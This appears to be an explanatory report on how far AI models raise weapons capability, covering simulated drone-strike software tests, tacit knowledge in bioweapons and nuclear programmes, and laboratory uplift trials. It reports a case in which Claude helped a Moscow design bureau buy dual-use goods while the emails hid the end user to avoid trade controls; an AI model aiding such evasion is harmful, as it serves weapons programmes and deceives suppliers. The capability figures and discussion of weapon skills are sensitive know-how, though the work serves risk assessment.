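In the main test, the drone had to hit a vehicle that the testers had already pointed out to it. A model wrote the software, received data from a simulated flight much as a human engineer would, and revised its code before the next attempt. Each trial allowed twelve launches. The testers used nine settings, which differed in how the vehicle moved, how well it stood out and what surrounded it. With five trials per setting, each model made 540 launches. The share of launches that hit the vehicle was as follows.

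| Model | Parked, highly visible vehicle | Vehicle moving at road speed | All nine settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 80% | 47% | 20% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 70% | 20% | 13% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 53% | 17% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 15% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5% | 0% | 0.7% |

Only Opus 5 hit a vehicle in dull colours, and it did so on 8% of its launches. When the vehicle was camouflaged, took evasive action or had decoys around it, every model's success rate was close to zero.

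These percentages count every launch, including early ones in which a model was still finding its mistakes, so they probably understate how well the final software flew. The 20% average depends on which nine settings the testers chose, and does not predict how often a real drone would hit. With only five trials per setting, the gap between the two Mythos models may be due to chance, but the much larger gap between the strongest and weakest models probably isn't.

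Two other tests had a similar pattern. In one, the software had to drop an object close to a target. When the target stood still, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 succeeded on almost every flight and Kimi K3 on 83%. When the target weaved and the wind gusted, Opus 5 succeeded on 28% of flights, and no other model succeeded on more than 7%. In the other test, the drone had to reach a destination while the testers interfered with its satellite navigation. Most of the models could fly the route with a clean signal, but none succeeded under the most severe interference.

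All of this happened in simulation, and Anthropic accepts that nothing replaces hardware testing for a weapon that has to work on a battlefield. The simulated camera images were simpler than real ones, which made parts of the task easier, but real drones can carry better cameras than the simulated one. The company regards the results as a minimum because the models worked without internet access, ready-made solutions or a human partner. That is reasonable for the software but less certain for a complete weapon, whose parts can fail in ways that a simulator does not include.

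The tests also did not measure uplift, as Anthropic acknowledges, and no people took part in them. They showed that the best models can do a good deal of this specialised engineering by themselves, and that the open-weight model was some way behind.

### How long materials will remain a constraint

Anthropic expects more groups to be able to develop precise weapons as models take over expert work on guidance. It also expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now", with a lack of materials holding back many of the groups that gain new expertise. It calls for research into whether AI can help these groups overcome that lack.

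The second Russian case shows one way it might. A self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to buy goods with both civilian and military uses, probably for Russian government and defence customers. The goods included magnetic sensors, solar cells for spacecraft and oxygen equipment for aircrews. Claude looked for suppliers and intermediaries, wrote requests for quotes in three languages and drafted tender documents. Claude and software that collected prices from online marketplaces did work that would otherwise have occupied a clerk. In briefings, the manager described the purpose as avoiding European trade controls, and the emails to suppliers hid who would use the goods.

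Claude reduced the labour of buying goods in this case, and may also have made the purchases harder to spot. Anthropic considers this kind of activity particularly difficult to identify, because each request looks like routine business. But someone still had to make the goods, agree to sell them and ship them, and it is unclear how many reached the intended customers. Such help is most useful to a buyer who has money and whose main problem is paperwork. It is much less useful to someone who wants fissile material, which has no open market.

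The constraint is also much weaker for some weapons than for others. Small drones use parts that hobbyists and businesses commonly buy, so a group may need better software most. Long-range missiles also require specialised manufacturing, and building a nuclear weapon requires a whole industry.

Robots could eventually reduce the need for human labour in manufacturing. Factories already use millions of them, but mostly for repetitive tasks in places designed around them, and companies are still testing more general-purpose robots on simple jobs such as moving parts and boxes. Replacing workers would save wages and remove people who might reveal the work, but producers would still need raw materials and would have to buy and maintain the robots.

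Laboratory automation is further along. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that a model had designed successive rounds of experiments on making proteins and an automated laboratory had carried them out, though people still handled some of the materials. Such laboratories work with small volumes of liquid, so they matter more for biology than for weapons that need tons of material or a large plant. Some accept orders from outside customers, who then don't need their own facility, but the operator can inspect what they order.

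If robots one day make large plants cheap to build and run, more governments, and perhaps some wealthy groups, could afford a plant that only a few states can afford today, but they would still have to hide something that large.

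## Tacit knowledge

Someone who has the materials, the equipment and detailed instructions may still fail for lack of tacit knowledge, the know-how that is hard to write down. Tacit knowledge matters most for biological weapons, because much of the equipment is dual-use and commercially available, so materials are less of an obstacle than for nuclear weapons. Language models seem well suited to weakening this friction because they can answer a beginner's questions much as an experienced colleague would. Specialists disagree about whether this help is enough to make up for missing tacit knowledge.

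### Knowing more than one can tell

The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who turned to philosophy. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". He argued against the view of science as a body of fully explicit statements. According to Delaney's *Knowledge, tacit* (1998), he thought this view could not account for discovery. Scientists also depend on traditions, inherited practices and prejudgments that they rarely state. A blog post on the weapons debate, *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), also traces the idea to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued in 1945 that buyers and sellers act on local understanding they often cannot fully explain.

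Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes the social scientists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". They call knowledge explicit if people can express it in words or symbols, and can therefore store it, copy it and send it to strangers. The usual example of tacit knowledge is riding a bicycle, because most riders could not say how they keep their balance and nobody teaches a child to ride with a list of instructions. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether the knowledge cannot be written down or just hasn't been. A model may be able to supply what experts could write down but haven't, but a learner will still need practice or a teacher for what nobody can write down, however good the text.

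### Judgment, bodily skill and teams

The usual division of tacit knowledge into three kinds comes from the sociologist Harry Collins. Revill and Jefferson applied it to weapons programmes, and Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris used it in *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (2014) to question claims that biology was becoming easy.

Weak tacit knowledge is judgment that experts could in principle write down but have not, because they are unable or unwilling to, or because it is impractical. A baker may know that dough needs longer to rise on a cold day, though the recipe does not mention it. Revill and Jefferson argued that information technology had eroded some tacit knowledge before language models existed. It presumably eroded weak tacit knowledge most, since people post much online that they would never put in a textbook.

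Somatic tacit knowledge is bodily skill. A learner acquires it only through practice, usually with many failures or beside someone who already has the skill. The learner may find out from a description what to practise, but still has to practise it.

Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a team. It develops when experts from different fields work together, and it is more than they would know separately.

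*Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023), an early attempt to forecast how AI would affect each kind of tacit knowledge, predicted that bodily skill would be largely unaffected. It suggested that AI assistants could make up for missing weak knowledge by giving tailored advice, and for missing communal knowledge by drawing on many disciplines at once. The prediction about weak knowledge is easy to accept. Whether the one about communal knowledge holds depends on what that knowledge consists of. If it is mostly the combined expertise of specialists, a model trained on the literature of every field could replace much of it. But if team members create it by working together on a particular project, that literature doesn't contain it.

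Collins is more sceptical. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), a paper on tacit knowledge and machines, Collins and Thorne argued in 2026 that scientists use knowledge formed in conversation within small, closed groups of experts to decide which papers to take seriously. Language models currently have no access to those conversations. But this argument is about judging research, and someone repeating established work may have little need for that kind of judgment.

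### Uninventing the bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi argued in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995) that the common claim that nuclear weapons cannot be uninvented is largely wrong. The physics will survive in textbooks, but the skill of turning it into a weapon exists in the people who have practised it. If they died without training successors, anyone who wanted to build the bomb again would have to go through something like the original process of invention.

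The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected designing the bomb to be the easy part. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too simple. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Soviet designers set out to copy it, with Stalin's full backing, and took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to create it. Britain also began by trying to copy the bomb. Several British scientists had worked on the original, but Britain still took longer than the Manhattan Project and produced a significantly different design.

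These delays were not all due to missing know-how. Neither country could test a bomb until it had produced plutonium, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that this took a massive effort in the war-damaged Soviet Union. The changes to the British design are better evidence of missing know-how, because Britain had people with direct experience. They suggest that the knowledge was spread across a whole laboratory and that a few members could not take all of it home.

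MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed designers at the two main American weapons laboratories. The designers were emphatic that their work still required human judgment, even with computer programs of up to a million lines. By the mid-1990s, the country had no more than a few dozen fully experienced designers left, and the number was falling.

The United States later lost some of its manufacturing know-how by accident. In the 2000s it wanted to resume production of a classified warhead material, code-named Fogbank, but it had kept few records of the process and most of the people who knew it had left. Even with its wealth and an existing weapons industry, the country managed to make the material again only after years of delay.

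MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise thought determined governments could reinvent the bomb after disarmament, though with more difficulty than most people assumed. They accepted that someone willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) also gives the loss of tacit knowledge a limited role, as one part of dismantling a nuclear weapons complex, along with breaking up its institutions and supply of materials and changing what the weapons mean to people.

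### Written instructions at Stepnogorsk

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, has made a similar case about biological weapons, based partly on interviews with people who worked in the American and Soviet programmes. Her 2026 article *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Soviet Kazakhstan, that was supposed to produce a weapon designed by a Russian institute. The plant received samples and extensive written instructions, but still took five years to produce the weapon.

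The plant's staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until a team from the Russian institute came to work beside them. Even then, they needed three more years of experiments to adapt the process to local equipment, expertise and conditions. The weapon they finally produced differed from the original.

Expertise in civilian biology did not transfer quickly either. *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, describes another Soviet facility that recruited leading civilian specialists. They took about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists training them. Veterans of the American programme, which had started with no such experience, told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough.

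These cases are strong evidence that written instructions were not enough for the two governments to get what they wanted, which was weapons that armed forces could produce in quantity and rely on. The figures do not show how long it would take to make a cruder weapon. The American estimate is also a recollection of when people felt confident, which may have been later than when they became capable.

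Ben Ouagrham-Gormley also noticed that former weapons scientists tended to change their minds during interviews. When she asked whether terrorists could make a biological weapon, they first said it would be easy. She then had them go through the work from beginning to end, and at each stage they mentioned something else the terrorists would have to know. One concluded that it was not so simple after all. Experts may forget how much they had to learn, and so overestimate what beginners can do. Almost any project may also look harder once someone has listed all its parts.

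Synthetic biology prompted a version of this argument. The field's founders wanted to make biology easier to engineer, and in 2009 two political scientists, Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye, described it as a "sustained, well-funded assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". Jefferson and colleagues replied that professional laboratories were still struggling with every stage of the engineering process that amateurs would supposedly find easy. Scientists at their workshop compared the field to aviation. Manufacturers build aircraft systematically from standard, well-understood parts, but this does not enable a member of the public to build and fly one.

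The dispute put synthetic biologists in what *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* calls a conundrum. If tacit knowledge still mattered, outsiders posed less of a threat, but the field had not yet delivered what its founders promised. If engineering had made tacit knowledge unnecessary, the field was fulfilling that promise, but the danger from outsiders was also becoming real.

### Putting the skills into words

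*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, is the most direct attack on the idea of a tacit-knowledge barrier. It argues that safety assessments of AI models give a false sense of security when they rely on this barrier. An assessor who believes in it may conclude that the risk is low even when a model gives accurate instructions, on the assumption that the user would lack the skill to follow them.

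In the abstract of an earlier version from June 2025, Brent and McKelvey call it a mistake to assume that developing biological weapons requires skills that people cannot easily put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* explains that, under their strict definition, knowledge stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. They divide a technical project into "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and carrying out procedures, and argue that language models can describe these elements.

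One of their main examples is the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people in 2011. He had no scientific training but learned enough from the internet to build a bomb. They consider the work he described more complex than much of the laboratory work at issue. They also questioned three AI models from 2024 about a virology test case and judged that all three gave accurate guidance.

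The Breivik case shows that a determined person can learn difficult technical work without a teacher, but not that the work required no tacit knowledge. By his own account, he repeatedly had to solve unexpected problems, which is how people usually acquire such knowledge. His is also a single successful attempt, and nobody knows how many people have tried something comparable and given up. The conversations with models show that the advice existed in words, as the argument requires, but they did not test whether a beginner could act on it.

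Research on ordinary workplaces supports part of Brent and McKelvey's position. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) describes a way to extract experts' unwritten judgment without relying on their own explanations. A model looks for patterns in their decisions and turns them into steps that novices can follow. So an expert's inability to explain a judgment does not prove that nobody can explain it. But the method captures decisions, not hand movements, and it requires a record of experts at work, which an outsider to a weapons program does not have. A government laboratory could presumably use something like it to preserve the judgment of weapons designers who are about to retire, which would make the bomb harder to uninvent.

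### From days to years

In October 2026, SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological attacks and accidents, published *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak. They accept the three kinds of tacit knowledge but consider them the wrong way to assess risk, because some bodily skills take little time to learn and some expert judgment is hard to acquire but unnecessary for causing harm. They instead rank laboratory skills by how long a beginner needs to learn them.

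| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common faults that have known remedies | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local equipment and conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing faults that no document covers | Years |

They say that critics treat all of this as a single barrier, which makes it look harder to overcome than it is. They accept that expert judgment is a real obstacle for novices and often takes years of practice with mentors who are not readily available. But they say basic skills are well documented, take weeks to learn, and often leave room for mistakes.

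The ranking agrees better with the Soviet history than its title suggests. The staff at Stepnogorsk spent three years adapting a process to a new site, and SecureBio estimates months to years for that skill. Its estimates for basic skills are less certain. They seem to come mainly from the experience of its scientists, who have about sixty years of laboratory work between them. People with that much practice may underestimate how hard these skills are for beginners, as the weapons veterans did at first.

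Both sides cite as evidence iGEM, a competition in which student teams design and build biological systems. Jia and colleagues note that some 7,500 students take part each year, including high-school pupils, which suggests that many people can acquire basic competence. Jefferson and colleagues drew on studies of individual teams, which had considerable help from senior academics and left most of the laboratory work to students with biological training. One member had hoped to gain laboratory experience but gave up after a few weeks because there was not enough time to learn the basics.

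These observations are compatible. Many young people can learn basic laboratory work if they have teachers, a suitable building and several months. A person working alone and in secret has neither the teachers nor the building, and the competition provides no evidence about how such a person would do. SecureBio estimates that manual techniques take weeks to learn without supervision instead of days, so the lack of a teacher slows learning of the simplest skills but does not prevent it.

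### Which skills an attacker needs

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley agrees with Jia and colleagues that some skills take years to acquire, but they disagree about whether an attacker needs them. Jia and colleagues hold that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational skills. If they are right, an attacker who lacks expert judgment would be limited but could still do serious harm.

In a 2026 article, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects both the short list of skills and the definition behind it. She says analysts avoid the problem by treating tacit knowledge as a collection of laboratory tips that better tools can turn into text. In her view, such tips are only one form of it. Individuals also have skills they are unaware of, which others pick up only by working beside them for long periods, often without either person noticing. Teams have knowledge that no member fully possesses and that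 tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Organisations have further know-how in their habits and division of work. No single person can have all of this, and she considers all of it necessary for repeating past work or adapting it to a new purpose.

She also objects that most assessments stop too early. They cover whether AI could help a lone actor or small group obtain a dangerous organism, but turning that organism into a weapon takes several more stages. Each requires its own skills, and a failure at any of them can ruin the earlier work. Secrecy makes these skills even harder to learn.

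Her account fits a state programme well. It is less convincing as a list of what every attacker needs, because it is based on programmes that had to meet military requirements. As with radiological weapons, a small group may be satisfied with a weapon that no army would accept. How much this lowers the skill required depends on the group's aim. A group that wants mass casualties may still face many of the later stages.

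Nobody can responsibly prove in public that foundational skills are enough, because a convincing demonstration would be a guide for attackers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same difficulty for research on AI and biological or chemical weapons. A realistic study could break national laws or the treaties that ban these weapons, its results could be dangerous to publish, and much of the relevant data is classified. Researchers therefore often test people on similar but harmless tasks. The public evidence for a strong barrier is mostly historical, which makes it easier to publish than evidence of a shortcut would be. For readers without access to classified work, the published record is therefore probably less reassuring than its volume suggests.

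A harmless task also has to require the right kind of skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) concludes that models may be lowering the tacit-knowledge barrier, but its participants worked only on computers, so it could not measure physical skill.

### Spotting wrong advice

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that users without basic knowledge of the field cannot tell when a model is wrong. She cites recent experiments in which AI-generated instructions contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed. In her view, even correct instructions would not be enough, because they are explicit knowledge and don't give the user manual skill or the ability to adjust to local conditions.

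SecureBio and RAND researchers have since found some support for the first part of this argument. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) re-examined a 2025 trial and found that the models had often given beginners incorrect advice, so lack of tacit knowledge was not the only reason they failed. Some failures that looked like clumsiness probably came from model errors that the beginners had not caught.

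This makes the restraint less durable. A beginner who cannot recognise bad advice is held back only while the advice is often bad, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. However, the need for manual skill and adaptation to local conditions would remain an obstacle even if every answer were correct.

Beginners can also learn from results. A novice cyclist who gets bad advice about balance falls off and knows at once that something is wrong. SecureBio ranks skills with clear signs of success near the easy end, along with common faults whose remedies are documented. A beginner who sees such a fault can describe it to a model and try again. This works less well when a mistake stays hidden until later or could have several causes. The user then has to decide what to tell the model, and may leave out a detail that an expert would consider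 important. Whether an attacker could manage without expertise therefore depends on how quickly and clearly mistakes become apparent, as well as on how good the model is.

The two sides disagree less about people who already have training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley accepts that AI may help experts diagnose and solve problems, although they would still have to test the answers in a laboratory. Brent and McKelvey complain that existing benchmarks overlook how AI can help skilled people as well as beginners. Trained people already have most of the hands-on skill and are better able to reject a bad answer, so a model can save them time even if it is sometimes wrong. An assessment that tests only novices will miss this benefit, and it is a poor guide to how much AI would help states, which can hire trained people.

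## What trials show about AI and laboratory skill

Experiments can partly settle whether models make up for missing laboratory skill. In an uplift trial, researchers randomly assign people to two groups that attempt the same tasks. One group has a model, and the other has only the resources they would otherwise use, generally the internet. With enough participants, the groups should be similar in talent, training and motivation, so a large difference in results probably comes from the model.

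### What a trial can say about an attacker

Volunteers in a trial do harmless substitute tasks, so researchers have to judge how far the result applies to an attacker. Volunteers have some advantages over an attacker, since they are given a laboratory and materials and don't need to hide. But they also work fixed hours for pay and stop when the study ends, whereas a determined attacker might continue for years. Nobody knows whether, on balance, these differences make trials overstate or understate what an attacker could do.

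A trial also measures the average effect on a group, while an attack may need only one person to succeed, probably someone unusually able or persistent. If models helped only the best 2% of users, the effect would hardly show in a trial with 75 people in each group.

Trials of AI also face problems that are rare in medical trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that people in the group without a model may secretly use one, and that a developer may change the model during the study. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who had run uplift trials or similar studies. The difficulties these people faced included models that improve quickly and participants who differ widely in how well they use AI.

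Organisations that report "uplift" can mean different things by it. According to the guidelines, researchers at RAND have used the word for any improvement in human performance, while the British government's AI institute has used it for help with harmful tasks. OpenAI has used it for the difference between two versions of a model.

### The Active Site trial

Before 2025, the debate about beginners relied mostly on written tests and a few laboratory pilots with at most ten participants. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, ran a much larger trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and about half were studying a biological subject.

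*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 77 participants to a group with AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group with the internet alone. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The second group's computers blocked AI tools. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI models before the groups were known.

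Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no lessons in laboratory work. Each task specified a goal but no method, and participants had to choose what they needed from a list that included irrelevant materials. They could try as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Three of the five tasks formed a core sequence similar to the work of building a virus, though the virus used in the trial cannot multiply on its own. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that succeeded at each task.

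| Task | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring genetic material | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row shows the main outcome, which the team chose before the trial began. It represents four people with models and five without, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed the result.

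The P value for this comparison was 0.759, meaning that if models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time. The trial therefore gave no sign that models helped people finish the sequence, though it didn't rule out that they help. The ratio between the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data fit a much lower completion rate with models, no difference, or a rate more than twice as high.

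The trial was this imprecise because so few people finished. Its planners had assumed completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the observed rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial would probably have detected a very large benefit but could easily have missed a moderate one.

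Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks to get a more precise estimate, in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimate that a novice with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. If 20% of people could do a task with the internet alone, for example, about 28% could do it with models. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true ratio has a 95% probability of being in that range if the analysis's assumptions are sound. They also estimate a probability of about 86% that models help at all.

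An unplanned analysis is weaker evidence than a planned one because researchers have more freedom to choose a method that finds an effect. In this case, several other methods gave similar overall estimates. The best guess is a modest benefit, and a benefit of more than about 2.5-fold is unlikely, at least for the average novice using mid-2025 models.

### Partial progress

Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The group with models was ahead at every step except the last step of assembling DNA. The steps are not independent, since someone who starts well is counted again at each later step they complete, so this lead is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, it suggests that models helped people begin tasks and get further before they failed or ran out of time.

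The clearest difference was in growing cells, where the group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average. The difference in success rates had a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05, and a P value of 0.025 among people who attended at least 35 sessions. But the trial compared many outcomes, and one could fall below 0.05 by luck. The guidelines for AI trials recommend a stricter cutoff of 0.005 for new claims of cause and effect.

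Specialists had expected growing cells to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge that people traditionally learn from a mentor. But more than half of the novices without AI models managed it using videos and written sources. The harder tasks involved more planning and more stages.

Participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Yet both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because videos show hand movements that text can only describe. Over the eight weeks, people with models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. In the model group, 40% never uploaded a picture to a model.

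The trial left out several things an attacker would have to do. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants worked on separate tasks without having to combine them into one project. Succeeding at all three core tasks therefore falls well short of being able to build a virus from scratch. On the other hand, participants had only eight weeks of half-days, which is a short time to learn laboratory work.

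### Wrong plans and unskilled hands

The low success rates fit the view that manual skill is the main obstacle. The DNA task seemed to support this most strongly. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 model users who requested materials for it as having chosen correctly, but only 12 succeeded. Most of the failures therefore appeared to happen during the lab work.

Rodriguez and colleagues, the SecureBio and RAND team that re-examined the trial, checked this against the participants' notebooks. Many participants had requested several options, only some of which were right, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 29 of the 60 had made planning choices that could work, so the other 31 would have failed however skilled they were.

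Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate from the original count. Rodriguez and colleagues treat this as an upper estimate of success at the practical part, because people who planned badly might also have been worse at lab work. If all 60 had planned well and succeeded at that rate, about 25 of the 77 model users would have completed the task instead of 12. That would be a large improvement, but most would still have failed, and this was only one of the three core tasks.

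The models often gave wrong advice about these choices, so the trial partly measured how good models were in mid-2025. It is less clear how much the wrong advice contributed to the failure, because the group without models did about equally well at the task. The models evidently helped beginners no more than the internet did, but they don't seem to have been much worse.

Planning of this kind is done entirely on a computer, where models have improved most. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the 2025 mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that they also handle badly worded questions better, which matters for beginners who do not know what to ask. A repeat of the trial might therefore find more uplift, although the 17 people who planned well and still failed show that good advice is not enough.

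### Larger gains on screen

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, published in the same month as the laboratory results, found a much larger effect with models of about the same age. Its 57 participants answered difficult biology questions or completed programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

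The 4.16 is a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. That is a large improvement, but novices with models were still wrong most of the time.

They still beat human experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, but the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. A written test may also favour models because of how its correct answers are chosen. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the correct answers in one of these tests are the consensus of a few virologists. Individual virologists often disagreed with that consensus, whereas leading models were good at identifying it. A model can therefore outscore most specialists without being able to replace one in a laboratory.

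Models working alone often scored higher than novices who used them. Some users evidently rejected good answers or failed to ask for them, and users in the study who deferred more to the models tended to do better. This suggests that uplift could grow even if the models don't improve, as people learn to use them or as AI agents take over more of the work. But deference helps only when the model is right, and participants in the laboratory trial who trusted a wrong plan could lose days.

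Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the difference between answering questions and working with one's hands, which is the usual explanation. But the laboratory participants also struggled with planning on a computer, so another part probably comes from how tests present problems. A test question already contains the relevant facts, while a beginner in a laboratory has to work out which facts matter and give them to the model.

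Real laboratory results are also messier than those in most AI tests. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks that require agents to interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built the tasks because tests based on charts and images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday work.

### What forecasters had expected

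Before the laboratory results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues give the median predictions for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks.

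| | Internet only | Models and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' median prediction was the furthest from the result, although they knew the work best. That median is uncertain because there were only 17 of them, but they made the same kind of error as the former weapons scientists who at first thought terrorists would find the work easy.

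The forecasters also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after they learned the results. Of the 65 people who answered both surveys, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. A small change makes sense, even after a surprising result, if novices in laboratories account for only part of the risk.

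Parry and colleagues then asked the forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 5% of the other group. Under that assumption, the median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.7%, so the forecasters thought a fivefold uplift would roughly double the risk. These figures are judgments about a rare event, and there is no long record of similar outbreaks to check them against.

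The forecasters predicted that if the trial were actually repeated, 7% of novices with models would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. They predicted this before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with a bad plan. Parry and colleagues note that models' scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected, so the predictions may be too low.

### After the 2025 trial

As of early December 2026, no one seems to have published a repeat of the laboratory trial with 2026 models. Such trials are slow. The original took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million, according to a co-author writing for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Developers released four new leading models while it was running. The co-author argues that the main shortage is of people able to run such studies, and proposes running one about every six months.

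The co-author also thinks trials of newly released models may underestimate the risk, because participants are slow to learn what a model can do and outside developers may need months to build tools that make it more useful.

Written plans are quicker to test than laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026) describes a study for Amazon in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Some used an unreleased model from the start, some used only ordinary internet resources, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Specialists graded the plans without knowing who had used the model.

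Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, amounted to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. By this standard, they confirmed uplift only for radiological plans. Biological plans showed the least uplift, although specialists rated the model's instructions as expert-level or better in 19% of the biological plans written with its help.

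A strict standard guards against false alarms but can miss smaller improvements. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are specialists' guesses about what would happen. After the study, Amazon trained the model further and changed its filters, and the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when the team retested it. The original results therefore describe what the model could do before release, not what the public can get from it.

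Gupta and colleagues conclude that researchers must test each type of weapon separately. For radiological weapons, planning may not be the binding restraint, since a better plan does not supply radioactive material.

### Novices or trained people

All of these trials tested beginners, and some critics think this is the wrong group to worry about. Trained people can make better use of a model, so they should benefit from a new one first. If developers wait until novices succeed in a trial, they may discover the danger long after people with some training could use models to cause harm.

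Two past cases give this argument some support. Several members of Aum Shinrikyo who worked on its weapons had advanced scientific training. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though the scientist died before any trial.

Novices are worth studying because they far outnumber specialists. If one person in a million wanted to cause mass death, a country of 300 million would have 300 such people, while a profession of 200,000 would probably have none. Even a small increase in what novices can do might therefore matter more than a large increase for specialists. Some specialists also have the necessary skill already, so they don't need a model to provide it.

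How much a model helps someone depends largely on how many obstacles that person still faces. A beginner who lacks planning ability, manual skill and the judgment to diagnose failures gains little from help with one of them. Someone with a degree and a year in a laboratory may lack only one, and a model that supplies it could be enough for them to succeed. Partly trained people may therefore be the most important group to test, because they far outnumber leading specialists and are much closer to success than beginners.

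No published trial seems to have measured how much models help trained people with physical laboratory work. The METR article calls for pilot studies but says they will probably be harder than studies of novices, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. A trial could account for these differences by having each person do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, and comparing the results.

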